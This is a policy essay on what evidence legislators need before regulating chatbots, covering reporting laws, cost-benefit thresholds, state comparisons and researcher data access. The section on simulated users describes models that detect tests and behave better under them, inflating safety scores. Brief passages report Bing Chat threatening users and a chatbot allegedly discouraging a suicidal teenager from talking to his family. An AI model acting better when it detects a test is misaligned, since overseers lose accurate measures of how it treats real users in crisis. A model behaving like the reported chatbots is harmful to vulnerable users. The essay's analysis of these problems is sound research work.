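JCOTS draws three lessons from how governments handled social media. Companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, scientific evidence alone could not supply timely solutions, and a lack of public information delayed intervention. It notes that much of the hard evidence about platforms' safety came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. In one case, New Mexico's attorney general won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety.

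JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that chatbot designs cause harm across the population. But it argues that some users have suffered extreme harm, that AI companies have not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily, and that a law can require the information scientists lack. It concludes that the observable risks justify legislation now, including duties to report incidents, and proposes to review the resulting data after one year.

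This is a good argument for acting on suicidal crises, but a weaker one for some of the other recommendations, such as a usage summary after every session or a default chatbot that avoids personal pronouns. For those, a legislator also needs evidence that the feature contributes to the harm, and JCOTS describes most of that evidence as correlational.

Mock (2025), in *How to Legislate in a Half-Known World*, defends a similar approach to social media and phones, arguing that lawmakers should act on a "rational basis review" of the available evidence instead of waiting for definitive proof. The phrase comes from a lenient test that American courts apply to many ordinary laws. Courts are usually stricter about laws that restrict speech, so a chatbot law could meet Mock's standard and still be struck down.

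### What trials of individuals can miss

A trial that finds little effect on individuals may miss a larger effect on society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an American experiment in which Facebook users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature produced 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends, so counting only the direct effect would have captured less than a fifth of the total.

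Something similar could happen with loneliness. Suppose chatbot users call their friends less, which makes the users lonelier by 0.2 points and the friends by 0.1. If those friends are in the trial's comparison group, researchers will find a difference of only 0.1, so they will underestimate the harm to users by half and miss the harm to friends.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who include Orben, also warn against inferring the effect of years of use from a short break. If people who had studied a language on Duolingo for years stopped for a week, they would still speak it about as well, but that wouldn't show that Duolingo had taught them nothing. Zhao's two-week trial of giving up AI has the same limitation, because it measured the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of having started.

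The argument is about social media, where users constantly influence one another. Most chatbot conversations are private, so effects on people other than the user are probably smaller. Interactions between people can also weaken or reverse an effect. These problems are a good reason to doubt a company that cites an inconclusive trial as proof of safety, but they are not evidence of harm.

Researchers can sometimes establish a cause without trials. Rebecca Foljambe, a family doctor who campaigns for safer screen use, reminded MPs that doctors made the case against tobacco with the Bradford Hill criteria. These include how strong and consistent an association is, whether it is biologically or socially plausible, and whether the suspected cause came before the effect. The evidence against chatbots doesn't yet meet these criteria as well as the evidence against tobacco does, partly because Folk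 and Dunn found better evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse.

### Working out a threshold

How much evidence a measure needs depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent. Let $p$ be the probability that chatbots cause a certain harm, $H$ the yearly cost of that harm if they do, $s$ the share of it that the measure would prevent, and $C$ the yearly cost of the measure. The expected benefit exceeds the cost when

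$$p > \frac{C}{s \times H}$$

The figures in this example are invented. A state has a million teenage chatbot users. If chatbots are dangerous, they cause 100 suicidal crises a year among these teenagers, and the state counts each crisis as a $1 million loss. A crisis referral prevents 10% of this harm and costs $500,000 a year. A ban for minors prevents 50%, because many teenagers get around it. The ban also deprives each teenager of homework help, advice and company worth $40 a year, or $40 million in total.

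| | Crisis referral | Ban for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm if chatbots are dangerous | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share prevented | 10% | 50% |
| Yearly cost of the measure | $0.5 million | $40 million |
| Probability of harm needed to justify it | 5% | 80% |
| Expected result if the probability is 30% | Gain of $2.5 million | Loss of $25 million |

The ban would prevent five times as much harm as the referral, but the state would have to be 80% sure that chatbots are dangerous before adopting it. The state would have to be only 5% sure to adopt the referral, and probably less in practice, because the referral might also help suicidal teenagers whose crises are unrelated to chatbots.

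The ban's threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. With 1,000 crises a year instead of 100, it falls to 8%. If each teenager would lose $100 a year instead of $40, it rises to 200%, so even certainty about the 100 crises couldn't justify the ban. Two legislators can agree about the evidence of harm and still disagree about a ban because they value teenagers' use of chatbots differently.

It also matters whether the state can undo a mistake. Suppose trying the ban would reveal within two years whether chatbots are dangerous, and the legislature would repeal it if they weren't. If chatbots are dangerous, the ban would gain $10 million a year for ten years, or $100 million. If they aren't, it would lose $40 million a year for only two years, or $80 million. The ban is then worthwhile if $100p > 80(1-p)$, which lowers its threshold from 80% to about 44%. By the same calculation, the referral's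 threshold falls from 5% to about 1%.

This works only if the state learns something from the ban that it wouldn't otherwise find out. If researchers would have the answer in two years anyway, the state could wait for it, and an immediate ban would again need 80%. Orben suggested to MPs that a government could introduce a social media ban one age group at a time, so that researchers could compare similar children with and without it. A small trial would be cheaper still, at $400,000 on the figures above to keep 10,000 teenagers off chatbots for a year, so a state could justify it on far weaker evidence than a ban would need.

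Politicians who start from the worst cases don't always make this comparison. Helen Hayes, who chairs the UK Parliament's Education Committee, said in May 2026 that inaction on social media can have "truly horrific consequences" in extreme cases, and her committee recommended a ban for under-16s. Such cases are a reason to put a high value on preventing harm, but they don't show how much harm a ban would prevent or what other children would lose.

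### Cases without a denominator

The comparison with a deadly toy is imperfect. When a child chokes on a toy, the toy was clearly involved, but people also die by suicide without ever using a chatbot. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and die by suicide at roughly the American rate of 14 per 100,000 a year. About 14,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot affects no one, and some will have discussed suicide with it. A collection of severe cases doesn't include a count of all the users the cases came from, so it can't show whether chatbots have added to these deaths.

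In a report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 14 British scholars warn that public debate often confuses effects on individuals with effects on populations. Supporters of early action can reply that some defects are obvious without population statistics. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to self-harm, its maker should fix it, whatever has happened to the national suicide rate. This is a much stronger argument for a crisis protocol than for a ban, because the protocol targets the defect and leaves other uses alone.

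Severe cases can also show how a harm develops. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) selected documented harms to identify their mechanisms and the conditions in which they arise. This is a sensible way to find features worth testing, but a review that leaves out benefits can't show whether a technology does more harm than good. Coroners could record chatbot use in every suicide, including those where nobody suspects a chatbot was involved. Researchers could then compare these records with chatbot use among similar living people to see whether it is more common among those who die by suicide.

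Lists of suspected harms can mislead in other ways. Reports may surge after a television story even if the harm has not become more common, and readers may take a high ranking as proof of harm. Companies may also replace a listed design with an unlisted one that is no safer. This has happened with chemicals. Some manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient suspected of disrupting hormones, with the closely related bisphenol S, which later raised similar concerns.

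Consumer Reports answers that pooling evidence makes people less likely to jump to conclusions after a single study. That should help with common harms, but for a rare one, researchers might need a trial with hundreds of thousands of people to show that a suspicion was wrong. An entry could therefore stay on the list for years because nobody could afford to disprove it. The list's managers could reduce this problem by rating the severity of each harm separately from the strength of the evidence, and by setting a date to review each entry.

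## The case for laws that produce evidence

A third view is that a legislature with little evidence should start by requiring companies to produce or disclose more. Legislators may agree on this even if they disagree about how dangerous chatbots are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the fullest case for such "evidence-seeking" rules. It is mainly about the most advanced AI models, but much of its reasoning also applies to chatbots' effects on users.

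Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Similarly, a ban on chatbots for minors is substantive, while a duty to report suicide attempts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these usually cost companies less and help reduce the uncertainty.

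The invented figures for a ban on teenagers' chatbot use give a rough idea of what information is worth. At a 30% probability of danger, the state should not adopt the ban. If it could learn the truth first, it would adopt the ban only if chatbots were dangerous, in which case the ban would gain $10 million a year. The expected gain is 30% of that, or $3 million a year, so a reporting law that settled the question for less than $3 million a year would be worth passing. Real reports would be worth less because they would settle it only partly, and reports that couldn't change any decision would be worth nothing.

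### Biases in the existing evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a legislature that relies only on existing studies will keep missing certain problems. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. After users found in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and a harmful reply in a simulated crisis is much easier to record than the slow loss of a friendship. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches.

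The people who produce the evidence may have biases too. In 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, authors appealed to technical performance far more often than to user rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. These findings are about computer scientists and may not hold for the psychologists who study chatbot users.

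The historical argument is that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". These cases are a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but they don't show that everyone who asks for proof is stalling. The evidence against cigarettes in 1965 was also much stronger than the evidence against chatbots is now.

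A more direct argument for compulsory reporting is that companies have an incentive to avoid written records. Lawyers advise them against putting dangers in writing, because opponents in a lawsuit can obtain the documents. Casper and colleagues therefore propose requiring every developer to keep safety records and letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. A company that had never tested its chatbot on suicidal users would then look worse than one that had tested it and found problems.

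Their list has 15 objectives. Those that matter most for users are risk assessments by the company and by independent outsiders, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions and found that only the European Union had enacted requirements for both monitoring reports and incident reports. The United States had met one of the 15 objectives at the federal level, by setting up an AI safety institute.

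Most of the 15 objectives apply to "frontier" systems, meaning the most advanced ones. They might not cover a small companion app that runs on another company's model, even though companion chatbots did far worse than general-purpose ones in simulated crises. To cover such apps, a chatbot law would have to place these duties on whoever offers the product to users.

### A dispute over the standard of proof

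Casper and colleagues were responding partly to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which argued that evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". That essay proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions.

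The critics called these milestones "unworkably vague" and said that an existing database of AI risks arguably met the first one already. They also objected that five of the essay's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because Bommasani and colleagues also favoured incident reporting and suggested a registry of capable models, though they gave regulators no specific role in either.

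All 17 and three colleagues set out more concrete proposals in July 2025. They now want governments to encourage testing before release, make major companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They want much of this information to reach the public as well as regulators. They acknowledge that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty, and they no longer ask for a high standard of evidence. They also disclosed industry ties, including those of three of the five people the critics had named.

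These changes answer most of the criticism, and the two groups now largely agree on what governments should do first. They still differ somewhat on compulsion. Bommasani's group would "incentivize" pre-release testing, while Casper's would let governments require it. The details also remain open, and Bommasani's group acknowledges that there are no precise standards for who must report an AI incident, what counts as one or who needs to be told.

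*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts more than observed harms as evidence, including modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). A legislature that accepts this definition can act when a system fails a crisis test, before anyone has been hurt.

### What lawmakers have asked for so far

The table covers the main legal tools for producing evidence about chatbot users.

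| Tool | Who must report what | To whom and when | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators: number of crisis referrals, and suicide protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly from July 1, 2027 | Law in force; no reports due yet |
| Virginia's HB 635 | Companion chatbot providers: incidents, safety test findings and figures such as crisis referrals | The public; figures every quarter | Not enacted |
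| Virginia's SB 796 | Operators with at least 500,000 monthly users: known deaths, suicide attempts, severe injuries and psychiatric emergencies linked to the chatbot | Attorney General, within 15 days | Not enacted |
| Commission's proposal for Virginia | Providers: risk assessments, incidents and user complaints | State health agencies; complaints yearly | Not enacted |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Federal health department: a study of chatbots and minors' mental health | Four-year study | Not enacted |
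| Federal Trade Commission orders | Seven companies: how they test, monitor and limit harm, among other things | The Commission, within 45 days of receiving the order | Data arriving by June 2026; public report expected in 2027 |

So far, only the federal orders have produced any information, and the public has yet to see it.

### California's annual counts

An earlier version of SB 243 would have produced much more useful reports. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, operators would have had to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, and to submit to regular independent audits. The version that passed dropped these requirements and limits the reports to referral counts and descriptions of protocols. It still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but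 they don't have to report the measurements.

Referral counts alone will be almost impossible to compare. Suppose two companies each refer 9,000 people. At the first, 10,000 users mention suicidal thoughts and the software catches 90% of them. At the second, 30,000 do and the software catches 30%. The first company has missed 1,000 people and the second has missed 21,000, but both report the same number. The law also counts notifications rather than people, so one person who triggers the hotline message 40 times counts as much as 40 people who trigger it once.

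California could fix much of this by collecting three more numbers: how many people use the product, how many different users received a referral, and what share of crises the software misses in a standard set of test conversations. It could also assign someone to act on the results, since SB 243 only requires the state office to post the data online. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) reports that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions.

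### Virginia's incident reports

SB 796 would alert the state to individual cases quickly, but only if the company knows about them. A company can rarely see what happens after a user closes the app, and it may first hear of a death from a journalist or a lawyer. The bill would treat each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $50,000. A company that reported a known death 20 days late could owe $1 million, while one that never found out would owe nothing for failing to report it. HB 635 would reduce this problem by requiring a way for users to report incidents, although the company would still compile its own public catalogue.

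JCOTS suggests a source of evidence that companies don't control. Community services boards, the local agencies that provide public mental health care, would give Virginia's behavioural health department data on mental health crises associated with digital products. If those boards recorded 60 crises involving a particular chatbot and its maker reported five, the state would know that the maker's reports were badly incomplete. This would work only if clinicians routinely asked about chatbots and recorded which one the patient had used.

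Stein and colleagues recommend linking incident reports to data on how people use a product. Fifty psychiatric emergencies among 100,000 users would be far more worrying than 50 among 10 million. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines doctors' observations of individual patients with monitoring of whole populations, and can then add warnings to a drug or withdraw it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since a doctor usually knows which drug and dose a patient took, whereas two people using the same chatbot may have completely different conversations.

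JCOTS proposes a review clause under which its staff would report after one year on the quality of the information and what the state had learned from it. A year is long enough to discover that companies have interpreted a form differently, but probably too short to detect an effect on health. The legislature should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. It could, for example, require a new reporting form if auditors found that companies had omitted more than a fifth of known incidents. Without such a test, supporters could claim that few reports prove the law works and that many prove the state needs it. Virginia would also have to find someone to do the work. JCOTS says the state has no designated oversight agency with the necessary technical expertise.

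### Long studies of changing products

Legislatures can also commission research, as Tennessee did with SB 1700. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could direct the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health to fund studies lasting more than a year. The studies would examine emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people, as well as the benefits chatbots are supposed to bring.

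A chatbot that changes every month would go through 48 versions during the four-year study in the SAFE BOTs Act. By the time researchers had linked a sleep problem to a particular voice feature, the company might have removed that feature. But some questions depend less on the version. Parents would still want to know in 2031 whether children who confide mainly in chatbots have fewer close friends at 17, and a short trial can't answer that.

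Researchers could make a long study more useful by recruiting a new group of children each year, so that they can compare 14-year-olds in 2027 with 14-year-olds in 2029. If they follow only the children who are 14 in 2027, they can't tell the effects of growing older from the effects of new products. They should record which product and version each child uses, and they should publish results every six months so that legislators don't have to wait for the final report. None of this would establish cause by itself, so the study would also need smaller randomised trials of particular features.

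### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The most powerful tool in use so far is Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission order companies to answer questions for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. In September 2025, the FTC announced orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test and monitor for negative effects before and after release. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had encouraged the study partly because of reports that employees had warned companies about doing too little to protect young users.

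Companies had 45 days after receiving the FTC's order to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving. He expected to publish a report "sometime next year", which would be quick, since such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said he had kept the number of companies small because he didn't want the report to describe an industry that had since changed. He hoped the report would help Congress and state legislators, who are otherwise working largely from anecdotes and well-known cases.

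The inquiry could reveal internal experiments that no outside researcher has seen, but not what companies never measured. It focuses on children and teenagers, and the maker of Replika did not receive an order. The report may also appear too late for state legislators who vote on chatbot bills early in 2027. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October on the Commission's more recent subpoenas, which belong to a separate investigation.

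### Learning from differences between states

Researchers usually use difference-in-differences to compare states that have a chatbot law with states that don't. They measure the same outcome in both groups before and after the law takes effect, then subtract the change in the states without the law from the change in the states with it.

Suppose that two states each have 500,000 teenagers. State A requires crisis referrals from January 2027 and State B has no chatbot law. Researchers count hospital visits for self-harm among teenagers, with these invented results:

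| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law) | 2,000 | 2,050 | +50 |
| State B (no law) | 1,800 | 1,950 | +150 |

Visits increased in both states, but by 100 fewer in State A than in State B. If both states would have had the same increase without the law, the law prevented about 100 visits, or nearly 5%. Someone who looked only at State A would see the increase and might conclude that the law had failed.

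Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If the visits are independent of one another, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of the four counts added together:

$$\sqrt{2000 + 2050 + 1800 + 1950} \approx 88$$

The 95% range therefore runs from about 273 fewer visits to 73 more. Researchers would need about seven such pairs of states for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large, and probably more, because real counts vary more than this calculation assumes.

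Even 5% is probably far more than a chatbot law could achieve. If chatbots contribute to 1% of the visits and the law prevents 30% of those, it prevents six visits out of 2,000. Detecting that would take about 1,700 pairs of states. Comparisons between states are therefore better suited to common outcomes that a law affects directly. If 10% of teenagers use chatbots for more than three hours a day, surveys of 2,000 teenagers in each state each year could detect a fall of about four percentage points. These surveys have to begin before the laws take effect, because researchers in 2028 will still have hospital records from 2026 but won't be able to survey that year's teenagers retroactively.

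Companies could undermine the comparison by changing their products everywhere. If OpenAI adopted State A's crisis protocol nationwide to avoid maintaining several versions, teenagers in State B would get the same protection. The researchers would find no difference between the states, even if the protocol had saved lives in both. They could check whether the product responds the same way in both states by sending the same test messages from each.

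States that pass chatbot laws also differ from those that don't. They may have more worried parents, or they may ban phones in schools in the same year. Researchers can check whether the two states followed similar trends for several years before the law. It also helps if laws take effect at different times, because a coincidence is less likely if self-harm drops in one state after January, in another after July and in a third the following January. Researchers should compare each state only with states that have no law yet, since those that already have one may still be responding to it.

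Even a good result would not show which part of the law had worked, because most chatbot laws combine several provisions. Neighbouring states could learn more by varying one provision, such as requiring break reminders every two hours in one state and every three in the other. Researchers should also avoid using incident reports to measure harm, because a new duty to report will raise the number of recorded incidents even if harm stays the same.

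### Companies that stop looking

Reporting rules can punish the companies that look hardest for harm. Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 1,000 dangerous conversations a month. One company reviews a random 10% of its conversations and reports 100 dangerous ones, while the other reviews a random 1% and reports 10. Anyone reading the public figures would think the first company's chatbot was ten times as dangerous. That company might then review fewer conversations.

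Voluntary or secret reporting has drawbacks too. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary schemes depend on goodwill and may get most of their information from an unrepresentative group of companies. They add that commercial interests and public safety can come into conflict where governments promise full confidentiality. A better solution is to check the same number of conversations at every large company. Independent reviewers could grade a random sample of 10,000 from each, using the same definitions, and publish the rate of dangerous replies. A company could then no longer improve its figures by searching less for problems, although the state would first have to decide how reviewers could see such private records.

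Cost is a more serious objection for small firms than for large ones. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed publicly to practices such as risk assessments, but that doesn't address the cost to a two-person start-up. An audit that costs $200,000 comes to 20 cents per user for a company with a million users, but $20 per user for one with 10,000. Having to complete a different form for each state would add to the expense, and the Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about differing state rules on privacy and disclosure.

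SB 796 would exempt small firms entirely, which would leave the state knowing least about the companion apps that may handle crises worst. A legislature could instead require every company to report known deaths and suicide attempts, which should be rare, and require only large companies to pay for audits. The state could test the small apps itself with simulated crises, as researchers have done.

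A legislature might also order a study to avoid making a decision. If chatbots are encouraging some suicidal users to harm themselves, those users can't wait for a report in 2027, let alone a four-year study. Casper and colleagues don't ask legislators to delay other rules until the evidence arrives. California's SB 243 has required crisis protocols since January 2026, a year and a half before the first reports are due.

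## Whether researchers can get records of real conversations

All three positions on chatbot law depend on records that companies hold. People who want sound evidence before supporting a ban need to know how users fare over months. Those who would act on severe cases need to know whether chatbots responded differently to the harmed users than to people who stayed well, a comparison that Moore and colleagues couldn't make. A state that requires incident reports needs a way to find out what companies left out. Without records of use over time, neither a chatbot's critics nor its maker can show whether it is safe.

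### What a useful record contains

Almost every researcher the Center for Humane Technology has spoken to about measuring AI's effects on people has lacked good data. The Center lists transcripts first among the data these researchers need. They also need to know the model version. They would learn far more if they could also follow each user across many sessions under an anonymous code, see which features were on, such as memory of earlier conversations, and link the chats to facts about the person, such as age, health or loneliness.

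Researchers need each person's sessions linked because people's use changes gradually. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist, calls the change from practical to personal conversations "relational drift". Mills Rodrigo reports that in interviews with nine people who had suffered delusions while using chatbots, more than half said they had first come for work and other practical tasks. A researcher with unlinked conversations would count the early ones as office work and the late ones as delusions, without knowing that they came from the same people.

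Dates and version numbers help researchers rule out explanations. Suppose a user's messages after midnight rose from 5 to 60 a week around the time the company switched on a memory feature in March. The feature might be the reason, but if the rise began in February, something else must have started it.

### Lawsuits, donated chats and WildChat

The public knows how Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT changed because his family looked for the data and then sued. According to the court filings, he started using it for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months. The family alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from talking to them and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. He died in April 2025. The Center for Humane Technology, which was an expert consultant to the family's lawyers, argues that his relationship with the chatbot contributed to his death.

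Unlike most studies, filings like these cover months of conversation, and a court can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish. But lawyers quote the passages that help their side, and the public sees only those. The ratio of six to one is hard to interpret without the full transcript, because chatbots usually write much longer messages than users, and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. People also tend to sue only over the gravest harms, and only when they have both the chats and a lawyer.

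In data donation, users choose to give researchers their own chat histories. The Human Line Project has collected submissions this way from 31 countries. Most concern ChatGPT, which may only reflect how many people use it. Donation doesn't require the company's cooperation as long as users can download their histories, but the people who donate may be unusual. Suppose 1% of a million users depend on a chatbot, and 5% of those users donate their chats, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The collection would contain 500 dependent users and 4,950 others, so dependence would look about nine times as common as it is.

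Researchers can reduce this bias by inviting a random sample of users and asking everyone the same questions, including those who refuse to share their chats. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, for example, such a survey could show whether the users who shared their chats were lonelier than the rest. The answers can correct only for differences the survey measured. This approach also takes time and money, and the Center for Humane Technology notes that such collections usually cover relatively few people.

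WildChat is a large collection of chatbot conversations that anyone can download. The researchers who built it offered free access to OpenAI's models and kept the conversations of people who agreed. Other teams can use the data to check a published result, which they can't do with a company's private records. However, much of the collection comes from obsolete models, and people willing to make their chats public may differ from those who confide in a chatbot. The Center adds that it is hard to verify where the conversations came from. WildChat also has no loneliness scores or medical histories linked to the chats.

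### Why simulated users are a weak substitute

Researchers can work around the shortage of real conversations by having one AI system play the user while they study another system's replies. This can produce thousands of conversations without exposing anyone's secrets. But it assumes that the simulated user behaves like a person, and researchers can only check this by comparing the simulations with a large set of real conversations, which they lack. For example, a simulated teenager may mention suicide in the third message, whereas Raine had been using ChatGPT for months.

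A newer problem is that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can behave better as a result. In simulations by Moore's team, commercial chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. Suppose a chatbot responds well to 80% of crises, real or simulated, but to 98% of those it detects as tests. If it detects 30% of tests, it will score about 85%. If the next version detects 90% of them, it will score about 96%, and its maker could announce that failures had fallen by almost three quarters, even though one in five real users in crisis would still get a poor reply.

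Testers can make their simulations harder for chatbots to recognise, but they may have to keep doing so as models improve. Simulations are still useful for finding faults before release. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer even in a test needs fixing.

### What companies choose to share

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses an AI model to summarise conversations and sort them into groups. Analysts see each group's description and size, while the system leaves out identifying details and very small groups. Anthropic used this method to study conversations with its chatbot Claude, and reported in 2025 that 2.9% were about emotional matters and less than 0.5% were companionship and roleplay combined.

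No outside team could match that coverage of real conversations with current models. But Anthropic chose the categories and decided what to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis with a different definition of companionship. The percentages also don't show whether individual users become more dependent over time. A company could publish figures for users followed over several months, although it would still need their consent to link those figures to a loneliness survey or a medical record.

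Some researchers get better access to the records by partnering with AI companies, as the MIT Media Lab did with OpenAI. The Center for Humane Technology objects that these partnerships are temporary and usually require inside contacts. Researchers also have to trust that the company has given them complete data, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering findings if they hope to work with the company again.

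Companies can end voluntary access too. X, then called Twitter, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that the British government expects Meta's new American safeguards for teenagers to reach British users. She asks who will be able to check independently whether they work, a question that also applies to every safeguard in a chatbot law.

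### Three models from medicine

Medical researchers also need private records about large numbers of people, and the Center for Humane Technology names three systems that provide them. One of them, UK Biobank, follows the health of half a million volunteers, and approved researchers anywhere in the world can study their data. A similar project for chatbots would ask volunteers to share their chats for years, answer regular questionnaires and allow links to their medical records.

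Such a study could find some of the rare harms that trials miss. If one participant in 10,000 developed a certain severe illness each year, there would be about 50 new cases a year among half a million participants. In under three years, researchers would have the 140 patients needed to detect a doubling of the odds among heavy users, on the assumptions used earlier for a case-control study. They would also have chats from before the illness began. Volunteers are still a biased sample. Only about one in 18 people invited by UK Biobank took part, and they were healthier than average.

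In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send them questions and receive only the results. The same approach suits chatbot companies well, because nobody has to build a central store of millions of private conversations that someone could steal or leak.

The European Genome-phenome Archive holds genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies and releases them only to researchers who meet strict consent terms. A similar archive for chats could hold collections that separate teams now keep to themselves. A committee could refuse a request from a team studying advertising if a donor had agreed only to research on suicide prevention. A chat history reveals things about friends who did not give consent, just as a genome reveals things about relatives who did not. An archive would make existing donations more useful,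 but the donors would be no more representative than they are now.

### One question to three companies

Suppose researchers want to check whether crisis safeguards weaken during long conversations, as research cited by JCOTS suggests. A query in the style of Sentinel could run like this:

1. The companies agree on a common format for their records, with an anonymous user code, the time and position of each message, the model version and the features in use.
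2. The researchers write a program that finds each adult user's first mention of suicidal thoughts in a given month. It notes whether this came within the first 50 messages of a conversation or later, and whether the next reply referred the user to a crisis service. They test the program beforehand on donated chats that trained people have labelled.
3. An independent panel checks the question and the program for privacy risks.
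4. Each company runs the program on its own computers. The transcripts, user codes and times never leave.
5. Each company returns four numbers, withholding any group with fewer than 20 users.

With invented figures, the researchers might receive this:

| Company | Users who disclosed early | Of these, referred | Users who disclosed late | Of these, referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 7,200 (90%) | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) |
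| B | 3,000 | 2,550 (85%) | 3,000 | 1,950 (65%) |
| C | 400 | 240 (60%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |

At all three companies, the referral rate is 20 percentage points lower in the later part of conversations. The query also shows that comparing overall rates is misleading. Company A refers 86% of its users and Company B 75%, a gap of 11 points, but at each stage of a conversation the gap is just 5 points. The other 6 points arise because half of B's users disclose late, compared with a fifth of A's. California's referral counts couldn't show the lower rate late in conversations or explain the gap between the companies.

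People who disclose late in a conversation may express themselves less plainly, so the figures would not prove that a conversation's length weakens the safeguard. Researchers could check this by placing identical messages early and late in test conversations. Auditors should also confirm that each company runs the program on all its records. They could open a few hundred test accounts, mention suicidal thoughts in each and see whether the totals rise by the right amount.

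Counts can leak information too. If one query returns 21 users and the same query without one small town returns 20, anyone who sees both results can work out that one person in that town disclosed suicidal thoughts. The panel would therefore have to compare each new query with earlier ones.

The larger weakness is that a chatbot company rarely knows what happened to the user. An insurer in Sentinel may have records of both a patient's prescription and their later diagnosis, so one query can connect them. OpenAI has a record of the conversation but not of any hospital visit that followed. Sentinel-style queries would therefore work best for studying what chatbots do, while a group of consenting participants like UK Biobank's would work best for studying what happens to people afterwards.

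### Compulsory access in the European Union

Companies may decline to answer such queries unless a law requires them to. The most relevant law is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, or ask a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" and request non-public data on their behalf.

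*EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these extra duties. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT's records, and it is uncertain how much of the product Article 40 will cover.

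ChatGPT's designation under the DSA rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these users are only part of ChatGPT's EU user base and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the new duties should cover a request for the names of election candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said the law's strongest obligations do not cover risks from the chatbot itself, including emotional dependency and addictive design. These risks are among the subjects that researchers of user outcomes most want to study.

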